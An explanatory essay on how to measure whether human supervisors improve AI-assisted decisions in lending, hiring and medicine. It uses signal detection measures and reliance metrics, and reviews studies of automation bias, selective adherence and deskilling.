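Two supervisors can have different hit rates because one is better at recognising errors, or because one is quicker to object. Signal detection theory separates these. Sensitivity is how well a person distinguishes wrong outputs from correct ones. The response threshold, which Langer and colleagues discuss as response bias, is how much evidence of an error she needs before she acts. The usual formulas are

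d′ = z(h) − z(f) and c = −½ [z(h) + z(f)]

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For the supervisor in the example, sensitivity (d′) is 1.53 and the threshold (c) is 0.51. A sensitivity of zero would mean that she could not tell errors from correct outputs at all. A positive threshold means that she leans towards accepting.

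The next table keeps her sensitivity the same and changes only the threshold.

| Threshold | Errors caught, of 100 | Correct outputs overridden, of 900 | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 84 | 270 | 286 |
| As in the example | 60 | 90 | 130 |
| High | 25 | 13 | 88 |

The same person goes from adding errors to removing some when she objects less often. No other threshold would do noticeably better than the high one, so 88 is about the most she can achieve at her present skill. To improve on that, she needs better evidence, such as the payslip beside the employment record.

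The distinction matters when a bank evaluates training. After a course on automation bias, officers might catch 84 errors instead of 60, and the trainer would consider the course a success. But if the officers had only become more suspicious of everything, the number of wrong decisions would have more than doubled.

Screen design can also change how much evidence people need before making a judgment, without changing their accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, some saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, and some explored evidence from the AI without a recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say the theme was present than people who worked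 alone, while those who explored the evidence showed no significant shift. Participants who knew more about the task did better, but their knowledge had no detectable effect on how much evidence they needed.

The experiment measured people's threshold for answering yes to the question, not for overruling the AI, and each person did only ten test puzzles. Still, a similar shift at the bank would be serious, and the bank would miss it if it tracked only the percentage of correct decisions. If the question is "is this applicant a bad risk?", a new screen could lead officers to refuse more people who would have repaid and accept fewer who would not, while that percentage stayed the same.

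These measures also work if the bank has a second AI review the first. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies them to language models acting as overseers, and distinguishes two possible effects of a long description of the AI's procedure. The description could make errors harder to recognise, which lowers sensitivity, or it could give the reviewer more to doubt, so that the reviewer rejects more correct work.

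### When one mistake is worse than the other

So far, every wrong decision has counted equally. We can apply the same figures to 1,000 head scans that a hospital's AI has marked clear, 100 of them wrongly. A tool with this error rate would be very bad, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. When the supervisor disagrees with the AI, the patient has a second scan, which settles whether there is a bleed. We assume a missed bleed does as much harm as 20 unnecessary scans.

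Without the supervisor, the harm is 100 × 20 = 2,000 units. With her, it is 40 × 20 + 90 = 890. She is now clearly worth having, although her judgements and the AI's together are wrong more often than the AI's alone. The condition for benefit becomes

h × e × (harm of a missed error) > f × (1 − e) × (harm of a needless override)

Giving all 1,000 patients a second scan would miss nobody and cost 900 units, so the AI and its supervisor together barely beat a rule that needs neither. An evaluation should compare supervised AI with simple alternatives like this one.

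The best threshold also depends on the harms. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about tests of how well people check AI work. The supervisor of the scans should object on slight evidence, while someone whose needless overrides do great damage should wait for more. In the paper's scoring, a serious failure caps the person's result, so good average performance cannot make up for it.

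Someone has to decide how much weight to give each harm, and the bank is not neutral, because a wrong refusal mostly harms the applicant. Any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires a normative judgement, as Langer, Dachselt and colleagues acknowledge in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of the 2025 seminar behind the framework by Gaube and colleagues. The bank should at least write down its weights before it sees the results, so that nobody can choose weights that make the supervision look good.

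### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Hits and false alarms show what the supervisor did with the AI's outputs, but not how those outputs affected her judgement. If she accepts a wrong refusal, she may have abandoned the right answer because of the AI, or she may have been about to refuse the loan anyway. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) consider this difference ethically important and measure it by recording the person's own decision before showing her the advice.

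Suppose an officer decides 100 files in this way.

| Her first decision | The AI's advice | Files | Her final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | Right in all 64 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Wrong in all 6 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Switches to the AI's answer in 14 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Keeps her own answer in 4 |

Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the user switches to correct advice after starting with a wrong answer, here 14 / 20 = 70%. Relative self-reliance is the share in which she keeps a right answer against wrong advice, here 4 / 10 = 40%. Both would be 100% for a perfect user. Schemmer and colleagues leave out the 70 files on which she and the AI agreed from the start, because it is impossible to tell from those whether she relied on the AI or on herself.

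One measure can improve while the other gets worse. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people switched to correct advice more often when explanations included examples than when they only listed the features that mattered. But people who saw examples were also less likely than people given no explanation to keep a right answer when the advice was wrong. A supplier who reported only the first result would make explanations with examples look more helpful than they were.

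Comparing figures for over-reliance also requires defining the term. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that about half counted every case in which a person ended up with the AI's wrong answer as over-reliance. By that definition, the officer over-relies in 12 of the 16 files on which the AI was wrong, or 75%. Schemmer and colleagues count only the right answers she gave up, which gives 6 of 10, or 60%.

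Neither method gives the bank a figure it can apply to its own officers, so it will have to measure their performance on its own files. Of the 22 studies, 20 tested novices and seven used a simulated AI. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) makes the same criticism of oversight research more widely, much of which consists of artificial checking tasks or pure theory.

### Why an override rate proves nothing

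Many organisations already know how often their supervisors overrule the system. In this example, three officers each review 1,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong.

| Officer | Errors caught | Correct outputs overridden | Override rate | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 55 | 15% | 60 |
| B | 60 | 90 | 15% | 130 |
| C | 15 | 135 | 15% | 220 |

Officer C could get these results by rolling dice. On a report that lists only override rates, all three look the same.

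The override rate is more informative once the bank knows how often the AI is wrong. If the AI errs on 10% of files and an officer overrides it on 3% of files, she misses at least 70% of its errors, even if all her overrides are right. If she overrides it on 15% of files, at least a third of her overrides are mistakes.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that build and test software, goes further and says that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. That suspicion is fair over many thousands of files but not over 100, since an AI with a 2% error rate has about a 13% chance of getting all 100 right. A low override rate can even be sensible. If the supervisor from the first example reviewed that AI, and both kinds of mistake did equal harm, she would do best to override about one output in 1,000. She might read every file carefully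 and still have almost nothing to contribute, in which case the bank should ask whether she should be reading them all.

### Testing a live system

To calculate hit rates and false-alarm rates, the bank needs cases where it knows the right answer, and it can create some by planting errors. A team outside the lending department takes closed files whose facts are now certain, puts the old mistake back in, and adds the files to the ordinary queue. One file might have an outdated employment record, another a debt counted twice, and a third the credit history of someone with the same name. The team intercepts each decision before it reaches an applicant or changes a record. Officers should know that the bank plants errors, but not when.

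The team also has to plant files on which the AI is right, to measure false alarms, and it needs more of these than of planted errors. Suppose officers catch 30 of 50 planted errors. The true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 74%, which is imprecise but usable. If they also override 20 of 200 correct outputs, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 6% to 15%. If 900 of every 1,000 outputs are correct, that range means between 56 and 135 needless overrides.

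The variety of planted errors matters as much as their number. Peh and colleagues cite research on performance tests in which people's scores depended heavily on which tasks they were given. They also warn that a test question no longer measures the same thing once candidates share it. Loan officers could likewise tell each other about planted errors. Even a varied set covers only the kinds of mistake that somebody has already discovered. If the planted errors are cruder than real ones, the hit rate will overstate how often officers catch real errors.

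The bank can ask officers to record their own decision on a random share of real files before the system shows its recommendation. These decisions fill the first column of the reliance table. Deciding first also makes officers think harder, so they may do better on these files than on the rest. The bank can check this by comparing the final decisions on the two groups of files.

The logs of ordinary work are a third source. Auditors tend to look at overrides, because they are visible and have a reason attached. In the first example, all 40 missed errors are among the 850 outputs that the supervisor accepted, so an audit of overrides would find none of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. A random sample of 85 accepted outputs would contain about four of the missed errors, enough to show a problem. The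 auditor should decide each file without knowing what the AI or the officer concluded.

*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes possible tests for compliance with Article 14 of the AI Act, ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive studies of whether oversight works. A bank that can't afford such studies can still be open about what it doesn't know. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate AI agents before deployment, treats the success rate of human review as something either to measure or to state openly as an assumption. If the bank states that it assumes officers catch half of all errors, a board member or regulator can challenge that assumption.

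### Results for each group

An average can hide the fact that supervision helps some applicants and harms others. The table splits the 1,000 decisions from the first example into two groups.

| | Salaried (800) | Self-employed (200) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions by the AI | 60 | 40 |
| Errors the supervisor catches | 48 | 12 |
| Correct outputs she overrides | 37 | 53 |
| Wrong decisions after her review | 49 | 81 |

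The reviewer reduces the number of wrong decisions from 60 to 49 for salaried applicants but doubles it for the self-employed. Perhaps she knows how to read a payslip but not business accounts. The bank could send self-employed applicants' files to a specialist, but it wouldn't know to do this if it saw only the combined total.

Langer and colleagues count unfair outputs as errors too, and point out that measuring how well supervisors detect unfairness requires first choosing a standard for it. Suppose a bank's system refuses 30% of applicants from one district and 15% from another. An analyst who believes that refusal rates should be equal will flag the difference. Her colleague, who believes that people with the same finances should have the same chance, may find nothing wrong if incomes differ between the districts. The bank can't score either of them until it adopts a standard, because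 the standard determines whether the flag was a hit or a false alarm.

### When the truth arrives late or never

Repayment records become available only years later and cover only the loans the bank granted, so they can't show which refusals were wrong. An officer who refuses every doubtful applicant will therefore have an excellent record, even if some of those applicants would have repaid.

A single outcome is also weak evidence of whether a decision was right. If the bank lends to 100 people who each have a 5% risk of default, about five will default even if every decision to lend was sound. Outcomes are useful for judging large groups of decisions. For instance, the bank can check whether loans that officers granted against the system's advice default more often than loans the system also recommended.

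For individual files, the bank should count how many factual errors officers catch, such as the couple's wrong length of employment, because it can do that without waiting for anyone to repay. When a file requires judgement, two or three experienced lenders can decide it independently, and the bank can compare the officer's decision with theirs. If the lenders often disagree with each other, the bank should report that too, because it can't fairly mark an officer wrong on a question that divides experienced lenders.

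The bank could learn about wrong refusals by granting a small random share of the borderline applications it would otherwise refuse. It would have to cap the amounts and accept some losses, and should exclude anyone for whom the debt would be dangerous. A hospital could not ethically run a similar test by sending home a random share of patients with suspected bleeds. Successful appeals against the bank's decisions also reveal wrong refusals, but not how many there are, since most people who could appeal may never do so.

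### Compared with what?

In the reliance example, the officer alone gets 74 of the 100 files right, the AI alone gets 84, and the officer with the AI's advice gets 82. Whether supervision "works" depends on whether the bank compares the 82 with the officer's score or the AI's.

A bank deciding whether to give its officers an AI system should compare officers using the system with officers working alone. Here, the system added eight correct decisions. The figure for officers alone should come from before the system arrived, because officers who have since lost practice would make the system look better than it is. To find out whether the officer protects applicants from the AI's errors, the bank should instead compare the results with those of the AI alone, and there were two fewer correct decisions with her involved. Article 14 is closer to this second question, since it requires oversight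 aimed at preventing or minimising the risks of a system already in use.

The strictest test is whether the human and the AI together do better than whichever of them does better alone. Schemmer and colleagues define appropriate reliance this way when the goal is performance, and the officer fails this test. The experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that most combinations would fail too. Sterz and colleagues also point out the irony that organisations often buy an AI because it should do better than their staff, and then appoint the staff to oversee it.

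*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) adds another benchmark, which is the best anyone could do by combining the person's own predictions with the AI's. The AI was right in 20 of the 30 disagreements, so if the officer had nothing else to go on, her best policy was to follow it every time and get 84 files right. She fell two files short of that, and twelve short of the 94 she could have got right only with hindsight, by taking the correct side in every disagreement. To beat 84, she would need some further clue, such as the age of a record, to tell her when to overrule the AI.

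Guo and colleagues also object to treating appropriate reliance as a yes-or-no matter, and they separate the reasons people fall short. An officer may misjudge how likely the AI is to be right, which better information could fix. Or she may judge that correctly but apply a different decision rule than the evaluator's, perhaps because she thinks a wrong refusal does more harm than the evaluator assumed. More training on the software won't change that view, and it isn't clear that it should.

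Even if the AI alone makes fewer mistakes, the bank shouldn't necessarily remove the officer. The law may require a human reviewer, and a test of 100 files gives little evidence about rare disasters. The bank can first try having her review only the kinds of file where she makes fewer mistakes than the AI.

### What accuracy leaves out

Some people would object to judging supervision this way. A person refused a loan may want someone to hear her out, explain the decision and answer for it, even if that makes the decision no more accurate. At the seminar that Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report on, the law scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg said the possible aims of oversight included human autonomy and accountability as well as reducing risk. She counted a human examination of a contested decision as one form of oversight, but noted that the AI Act's concept is much narrower. The EDPS also says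 that effective oversight should improve outcomes such as fairness and accountability.

The objection is correct that a hit rate can't measure dignity. But an officer who confirms refusals in ten seconds does nothing for an applicant's dignity, and an organisation that appeals to these values should have to show that it upholds them in practice. Parts of them are fairly easy to check. The bank can record how many applicants who ask for a person reach one with the power to change the decision, how long they wait, and whether that person considers their new evidence. It can also test whether its logs identify who made each decision. For the rest, it will have to ask applicants how they were treated. Researchers have given this little attention so far. Raees and Papangelis note that studies of reliance rarely let people contest or change the AI's advice.

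The two aims can also support each other. People with a good case are more likely to complain, so suppose that 30% of contested refusals are wrong. In every 100 of these, the supervisor from the first example, who did harm when she reviewed everything, would correct 18 of the 30 wrong refusals and wrongly reverse seven of the 70 sound ones. That leaves 19 wrong decisions instead of 30, and each of the 100 applicants gets a hearing.

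## How supervision worked in hiring, lending, medicine and public services

In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, tested whether 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany could stop an AI from discriminating. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) report in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* that these supervisors did not prevent discrimination and passed up advice that would have earned them more money. In similar tests, many doctors followed wrong advice that went against their training.

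### 1,411 professionals and 12 pairs of applicants

Gaudeul and colleagues wanted every choice in the experiment to have a real outcome, so they first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. Each applicant spent five minutes adding up sets of four small numbers and completed 61 sums on average. Each also played a trust game, in which a lender provides 100 points, an investment turns them into 300, and the borrower decides how many to pay back. Borrowers paid back 108 points on average.

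The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, which lowered their measured accuracy from just over 91% to 84.5%.

Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair. A hiring professional earned four points for every sum that one of her chosen applicants got right, minus a wage of 100 points. A banker received what one of his chosen borrowers repaid. A hundred points were worth €4.30. One group of 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from the fair AI, and 477 from the generic AI.

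The AI gave each applicant an overall grade and a grade for each characteristic, based on LIME, which estimates how much each fact affected a model's output. Both AI groups saw these explanations, so the experiment can't show what effect they had. The researchers also told people using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told those using the fair AI that it would not.

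| Average result | No AI | Generic AI | Fair AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums by the applicants people hired | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums by the applicants the AI preferred | n/a | 64.8 | 61.2 |
| Points repaid by the borrowers people chose | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
| Points repaid by the borrowers the AI preferred | n/a | 119.8 | 114.9 |

Professionals who worked alone did no better than chance at picking applicants, and the AI's advice did not improve their results. Even when the AI preferred one applicant by the widest margin, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one.

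*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a 2024 conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on the same experiment, reports that most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. But the advice they passed up was worth only 22 to 84 cents on average at the experiment's exchange rate. The AI's lead may also be overstated, because the researchers did not test the models on a separate group of people.

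### Which way the advice pushed

Without AI, the professionals tended to prefer women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but German professionals still preferred Germans. The generic AI shifted choices against women and Italians.

The two publications describe the shift against women differently. In the conference paper, discrimination against men turns into discrimination against women. The longer report shows a milder change overall. The AI's preference for men offset part of the professionals' preference for women, though male professionals ended up choosing against women. Nothing offset the AI's preference for Germans. Italian professionals had not discriminated against Italians on their own, but did so with the generic AI.

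The professionals also tended to choose the type of applicant they had said they preferred. Before the test, 51% had said they preferred male applicants and 60% Germans. Gaudeul and colleagues used this to examine the economist Khan's worry that even a fair AI could help a prejudiced person discriminate.

In one example, a woman would produce work of quality 7 and a man work of quality 6, but the employer will hire a woman only if she seems at least two points better. Without an AI, he misjudges them as 8 and 5 and hires her. With an accurate AI, he rates them correctly as 7 and 6 and hires the man. The experiment showed no sign of this effect. Personal preferences influenced choices about as strongly with either AI as without one.

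It is harder to say whether the professionals showed automation bias or algorithm aversion. The conference paper concludes that it was aversion, and EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), a summary by the team behind the study, describes them as having "largely ignored AI advice". The money they lost is consistent with that. But if they had ignored the advice completely, they would not have shifted towards Germans when the AI did. The advice influenced them weakly, and even a weak influence in a biased direction deprives some applicants of a job or a loan. The experiment also had no group that received equally good advice from a human, so it can't show whether the professionals distrusted machines or would have ignored advice from anyone.

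### What the professionals said afterwards

The researchers interviewed 13 of the participants and held workshops with seven of them. Most saw themselves as representing their employer, and some would have accepted a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people", one said. Another interviewee rejected the AI's discriminatory advice for practical as well as ethical reasons. Few knew of any organised effort by their company to prevent discrimination by AI.

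Many people believed that they could weigh how an applicant's circumstances fit together, whereas the AI just added up separate facts. Gaudeul and colleagues trace this belief partly to their choice of LIME to explain the AI's decisions. LIME presented a complicated model as a simple sum, which gave people a mistaken reason to overrule the model. A loan officer who sees "income" and "debt" on separate lines could likewise wrongly conclude that the software never compares them.

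The professionals asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. The report adds that organisations should let supervisors justify their overrides, review those overrides for bias, and give supervisors data on their own performance. It also recommends testing the final decisions for fairness, since testing the AI alone would miss the supervisor's effect on them. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) summarises this as a move from individual oversight to an integrated system.

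The request for guidance is sensible, but the interviews show its limits. If supervisors put the company's interests before fairness, the company may write guidance that tells them to keep doing so. A bank's rule on overrides would have to address discrimination explicitly, for example by requiring a second opinion when an officer's reason for refusing an applicant depends on where the applicant comes from.

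The bank also shouldn't rely on supervisors to report their own habits. People who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it than those who didn't say so. People told that their AI could lead them to discriminate rated it just as fair as the others rated theirs.

### Biased advice that almost nobody noticed

In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, people knew which kind of AI they had. In *When Bias Backfires*, Kuhl and Bush (2025) tested what happens when people are not told. Their participants were members of the public who took part online, not recruiters, and 294 passed the quality checks.

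Each participant played a hiring manager and made 60 decisions in three rounds of 20. Each decision was between two candidates, shown with a portrait photograph and scores for experience, education, references and soft skills. Participants decided alone in the first and third rounds. In the second, an "AI assistant" recommended one candidate. The assistant was really a fixed rule. When a man was paired with a woman, it always recommended the man to half of the groups and the woman to the other half, regardless of the candidates' scores.

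Half of the participants also saw a counterfactual explanation, such as "If candidate B's Education had been higher, I would have recommended candidate B." For mixed-gender pairs this was untrue, because the rule used only gender to choose between the candidates. These plausible but unfaithful explanations gave participants a seemingly respectable reason for a sexist choice.

People followed the recommendation 70% of the time when the candidates had comparable qualifications. The explanations did not significantly change this or how much people trusted the assistant. When asked whether they had noticed anything about the tool, only eight of the 294 participants mentioned a systematic bias. The question was optional, and about a third of participants had nothing to report, so a few more may have noticed without saying so. Another 51 guessed at how the assistant worked, suggesting for example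 that it favoured education or the candidate on the left.

In the third round, without the assistant, people who had seen recommendations without explanations now leaned towards the gender the assistant had favoured, while those who had seen explanations leaned the other way. Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations provoked some resistance, perhaps unconscious, but they did not test this. The reversal is no improvement, since a candidate who loses a job to overcompensation still loses it because of gender.

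This part of the evidence is limited. Kuhl and Bush counted only pairs in which both candidates had the same total score, and only 130 participants had seen such pairs both before and after using the assistant, leaving 31 to 37 people in each of the four groups. The third round also followed within minutes, so the experiment didn't test whether either effect would last until the next day.

Automation bias fits these results better than algorithm aversion, but only loosely. The candidates were close in quality, so accepting any single recommendation was rarely a mistake, but accepting the overall pattern was. If the carry-over is real, it also weakens the common safeguard of having bank officers judge a file before they see the score, because their judgement may no longer be independent after a year with a biased system.

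### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

The best-known evidence for automation bias among experts comes from a 2023 mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes how the researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

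| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The results in the right-hand column clearly fit automation bias. The radiologists had the evidence in front of them and the training to read it, but most still went along with the wrong suggestion. Experience more than doubled the share of correct ratings but didn't bring it close to the usual level. The middle column shows some of the opposite failure, because radiologists gave a different rating about one time in five even when the suggestion was correct.

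The review cautions against applying these figures directly to hospitals. The AI was simulated, and it was wrong on 30% of the later images. Radiologists would probably stop using a real product that failed so often, but one that rarely fails gives them less practice at catching errors.

A 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found more encouraging results for experienced readers. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the image as unremarkable in 63.3% of readings without AI but only 23.3% with it. The share fell from 60% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. With 30 readings per group, the exact percentages are unreliable,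 but as in the mammography study, the AI's errors influenced less experienced readers more.

The AI's apparent certainty also affects doctors. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 28 American clinicians diagnose breast ultrasound images with an AI that was right 81% of the time. When the AI displayed high confidence, the clinicians trusted it more, relied on it too much and became less accurate. When it displayed low confidence, they agreed with it less and took longer. This caution would be useful if the AI displayed low confidence on the images it got wrong. All the clinicians used the versions of the system in the same order, so practice or fatigue may have affected comparisons between versions.

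### Better results in working clinics

Trials with real patients have had more favourable results. The most important is MASAI, a randomised trial in a Swedish public breast screening programme. According to the 2026 position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. False alarms did not rise significantly. Most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests that finding them early was beneficial.

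In later results from the MASAI trial, women in the AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, cancers that screening missed and that appeared before the next screening. The trial could show that AI was no worse on this measure, but the reduction was not statistically significant. Screening with AI detected a significantly larger share of cancers and correctly cleared the same share of healthy women, 98.5%.

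*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) explains that the AI in MASAI sorted mammograms by risk. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate risk, and two read those with high risk, with the AI's findings to support them. The programme therefore gave more of its experts' time to the mammograms where a mistake was most likely.

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, hid the AI's results from the two radiologists who read each mammogram. The AI acted as a third reader, and if its risk score passed a set level, the case went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had seen a problem. This did better than conventional reading. Radiologists can't defer to a suggestion they haven't seen, so the design removes the danger that Dratsch and colleagues demonstrated, at least until the discussion begins.

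MASAI compared two ways of running a whole screening programme, and its headline figures don't show how often radiologists caught the AI's errors. A programme could find more cancers even if its radiologists deferred too much to the AI, as long as the AI was good enough. Finding more cancers may be what matters to patients, but it doesn't show whether supervision works.

The findings may also not apply elsewhere. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) reports that only one randomised trial, in one country and with one AI system, has shown an increase in cancer detection. AI's accuracy on its own varied so much between studies that the review recommends that each screening programme test a system locally before using it. No trial has yet shown an effect on deaths.

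AI also helps doctors find polyps during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (2026) reports that doctors using AI in randomised trials consistently found more adenomas, the growths that can turn into cancer, though mainly very small ones. They also removed 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which may mean extra procedures, laboratory costs and worry without preventing any cancer.

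The number of extra removals doesn't show whether doctors were deferring to the software or being cautious. Automation bias could lead them to remove whatever the software marks. A careful doctor might also remove more polyps, because removing a harmless one usually does much less damage than leaving a dangerous one, so it makes sense to act on slight evidence.

### Do doctors lose the skill they need to supervise?

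A Polish study supports the concern that people who rely on AI become worse at working without it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before their clinics introduced it, and in 22.4% of those done without AI afterwards. The study was observational, so something else, such as the mix of patients, may have changed over the same period.

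*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested the same concern in Norway, where researchers planned in advance to withdraw the AI. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was withdrawn. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

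| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Inexperienced doctors found significantly more polyps while they had the AI. Pedersen and colleagues had expected some of this improvement to last, but after they adjusted for differences between patients, the doctors' performance after the AI was withdrawn was not measurably better or worse than before they used it. Experienced doctors did about equally well before, during and after using the AI.

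The Norwegian result gives some evidence against a loss as large as the Polish one, though a smaller loss remains possible. The Polish fall corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, where 1 would mean no change. That is just outside both Norwegian 95% confidence intervals for the change after AI, which ran from 0.79 to 1.34 for inexperienced doctors and from 0.76 to 1.12 for experienced ones.

Differences between the studies could explain why their results disagree. They differed in whether they counted polyps or adenomas, and not every polyp is an adenoma. Each Norwegian doctor performed between 69 and 312 colonoscopies with AI, which may be too few to lose a habit. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. It is too early to tell managers whether skill will decline.

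Taken together, the medical studies show why choosing supervisors is difficult: inexperienced doctors gain most from an AI when it is right, but are also the most easily misled when it is wrong. A hospital that gives the AI to junior staff to improve detection still needs senior staff to catch the AI's errors, and juniors must eventually become those seniors. If juniors improve only while the software is running, as in Norway, years of using it may not turn them into experts.

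### Officials who follow the advice they agree with

Automation bias and algorithm aversion are general attitudes to machines. Research on public services has found a third pattern, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) call selective adherence. People give an algorithm's advice more weight when it confirms what they already believe, and find fault with it when it doesn't. Gaudeul and colleagues also cite a study by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in which police officers followed AI advice when it matched their professional intuition.

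Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found selective adherence in one experiment but not in a later one with Dutch civil servants. The civil servants took part soon after a scandal over childcare benefits in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and the publicity may have made them more cautious. Similarly, Jussupow and colleagues found that only evaluators who were aware of gender stereotypes in society relied less on an AI with a gender bias.

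Selective adherence defeats the purpose of oversight and is hard to detect. A police officer who distrusts a neighbourhood will accept an alert about it and question an alert about somewhere else. Each decision looks as if he used his judgement, and the alerts he accepts seem to give objective support for what he already thought.

The hiring and lending professionals may have done something similar. The conference paper concludes that they followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched their own. Men did shift further than women towards an AI that favoured men, but the longer report is inconsistent on nationality. One passage describes the AI as influencing Germans more than Italians, while another describes a larger change among Italians. The evidence for selective adherence in that experiment is therefore weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests.

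Suppose a bank's system refuses similar numbers of salaried and self-employed applicants and is wrong equally often about both. If an officer overturns refusals almost only for the salaried, she is helping applicants she was inclined to believe and letting the system's decisions stand for the others. An overall override rate would hide this pattern, so the bank has to count overrides separately for each group and for each direction, from refusal to approval and from approval to refusal.

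Override rates from public offices need particular care because officials don't always decide freely. In Poland's employment service, some managers discouraged or prohibited advisers from overriding the algorithm that sorted job seekers, so a low override rate there would mainly reflect those instructions rather than the advisers' agreement with the algorithm.

Ghasemaghaei and Kordzadeh, also cited by Gaudeul and colleagues, suggest why people might follow biased advice even without such pressure. Decision-makers did not necessarily feel guilty about following a biased algorithm. They could treat it as an authority and see whoever had put it there as responsible.

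### What separates the cases

The most important difference is probably whether a supervisor can see the error in an individual case. An expert who looks properly at a mammogram can catch a wrong rating because it conflicts with the image. Gender bias in hiring is harder to catch because usually nothing in the file contradicts the recommendation. In the experiment by Kuhl and Bush, each of the assistant's recommendations was defensible, and only someone who kept a tally would have found that it always recommended candidates of the same gender.

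This also explains why expertise helped some people and not others. Very experienced radiologists resisted false alarms because they had experience with exactly what they were judging. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, 44% of the professionals had more than five years in their field, but working in a bank or a personnel department doesn't teach people to predict who will add up numbers quickly. They had six facts about each applicant and no documents to check. Under those conditions, the AI predicted better than they did, and they had no way of knowing when their own judgment was better.

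The professionals made 12 choices without learning how any of them turned out, so someone who wrongly distrusted the AI had no reason to change her mind. Feedback might have helped them judge whether to trust it. Those from banks said in the workshops that they wanted to compare the AI's past recommendations with what had actually happened. Breast screening programmes do get this kind of feedback. Biopsies show within weeks whether a suspicious image was cancer, and cancers diagnosed between screenings later reveal some of what everyone missed. However, the radiologist who read the image may not get these results.

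The incentives also differed from those at work. Ignoring good advice cost the hiring and lending professionals less than a euro, and participants in Kuhl and Bush's study received £4.50 whatever they chose. The pressure at work is stronger, but it may encourage the wrong decisions. Wrong refusals don't appear in repayment records, so a loan officer who worries about her own record has good reason to accept every recommendation to refuse and to question some recommendations to lend.

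Time probably matters too, although none of these experiments varied it. Participants in the study by Kuhl and Bush took 28 minutes on average to finish the whole study, or less than half a minute per decision. That is enough time to compare four scores but leaves little time to consider the pattern behind them. Low confidence scores made clinicians in the ultrasound study slow down, so the display can influence how long people take even without a time limit.

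### From the experiment to the workplace

None of the percentages from these experiments can predict results at a particular bank or hospital. Some features of an experiment make supervisors look worse than they are. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's workshops lacked information they would have at work, such as a CV and a real conversation with the applicant, and the "interview score" they received came from a short questionnaire. Participants' answers also had no effect on anyone's career or health.

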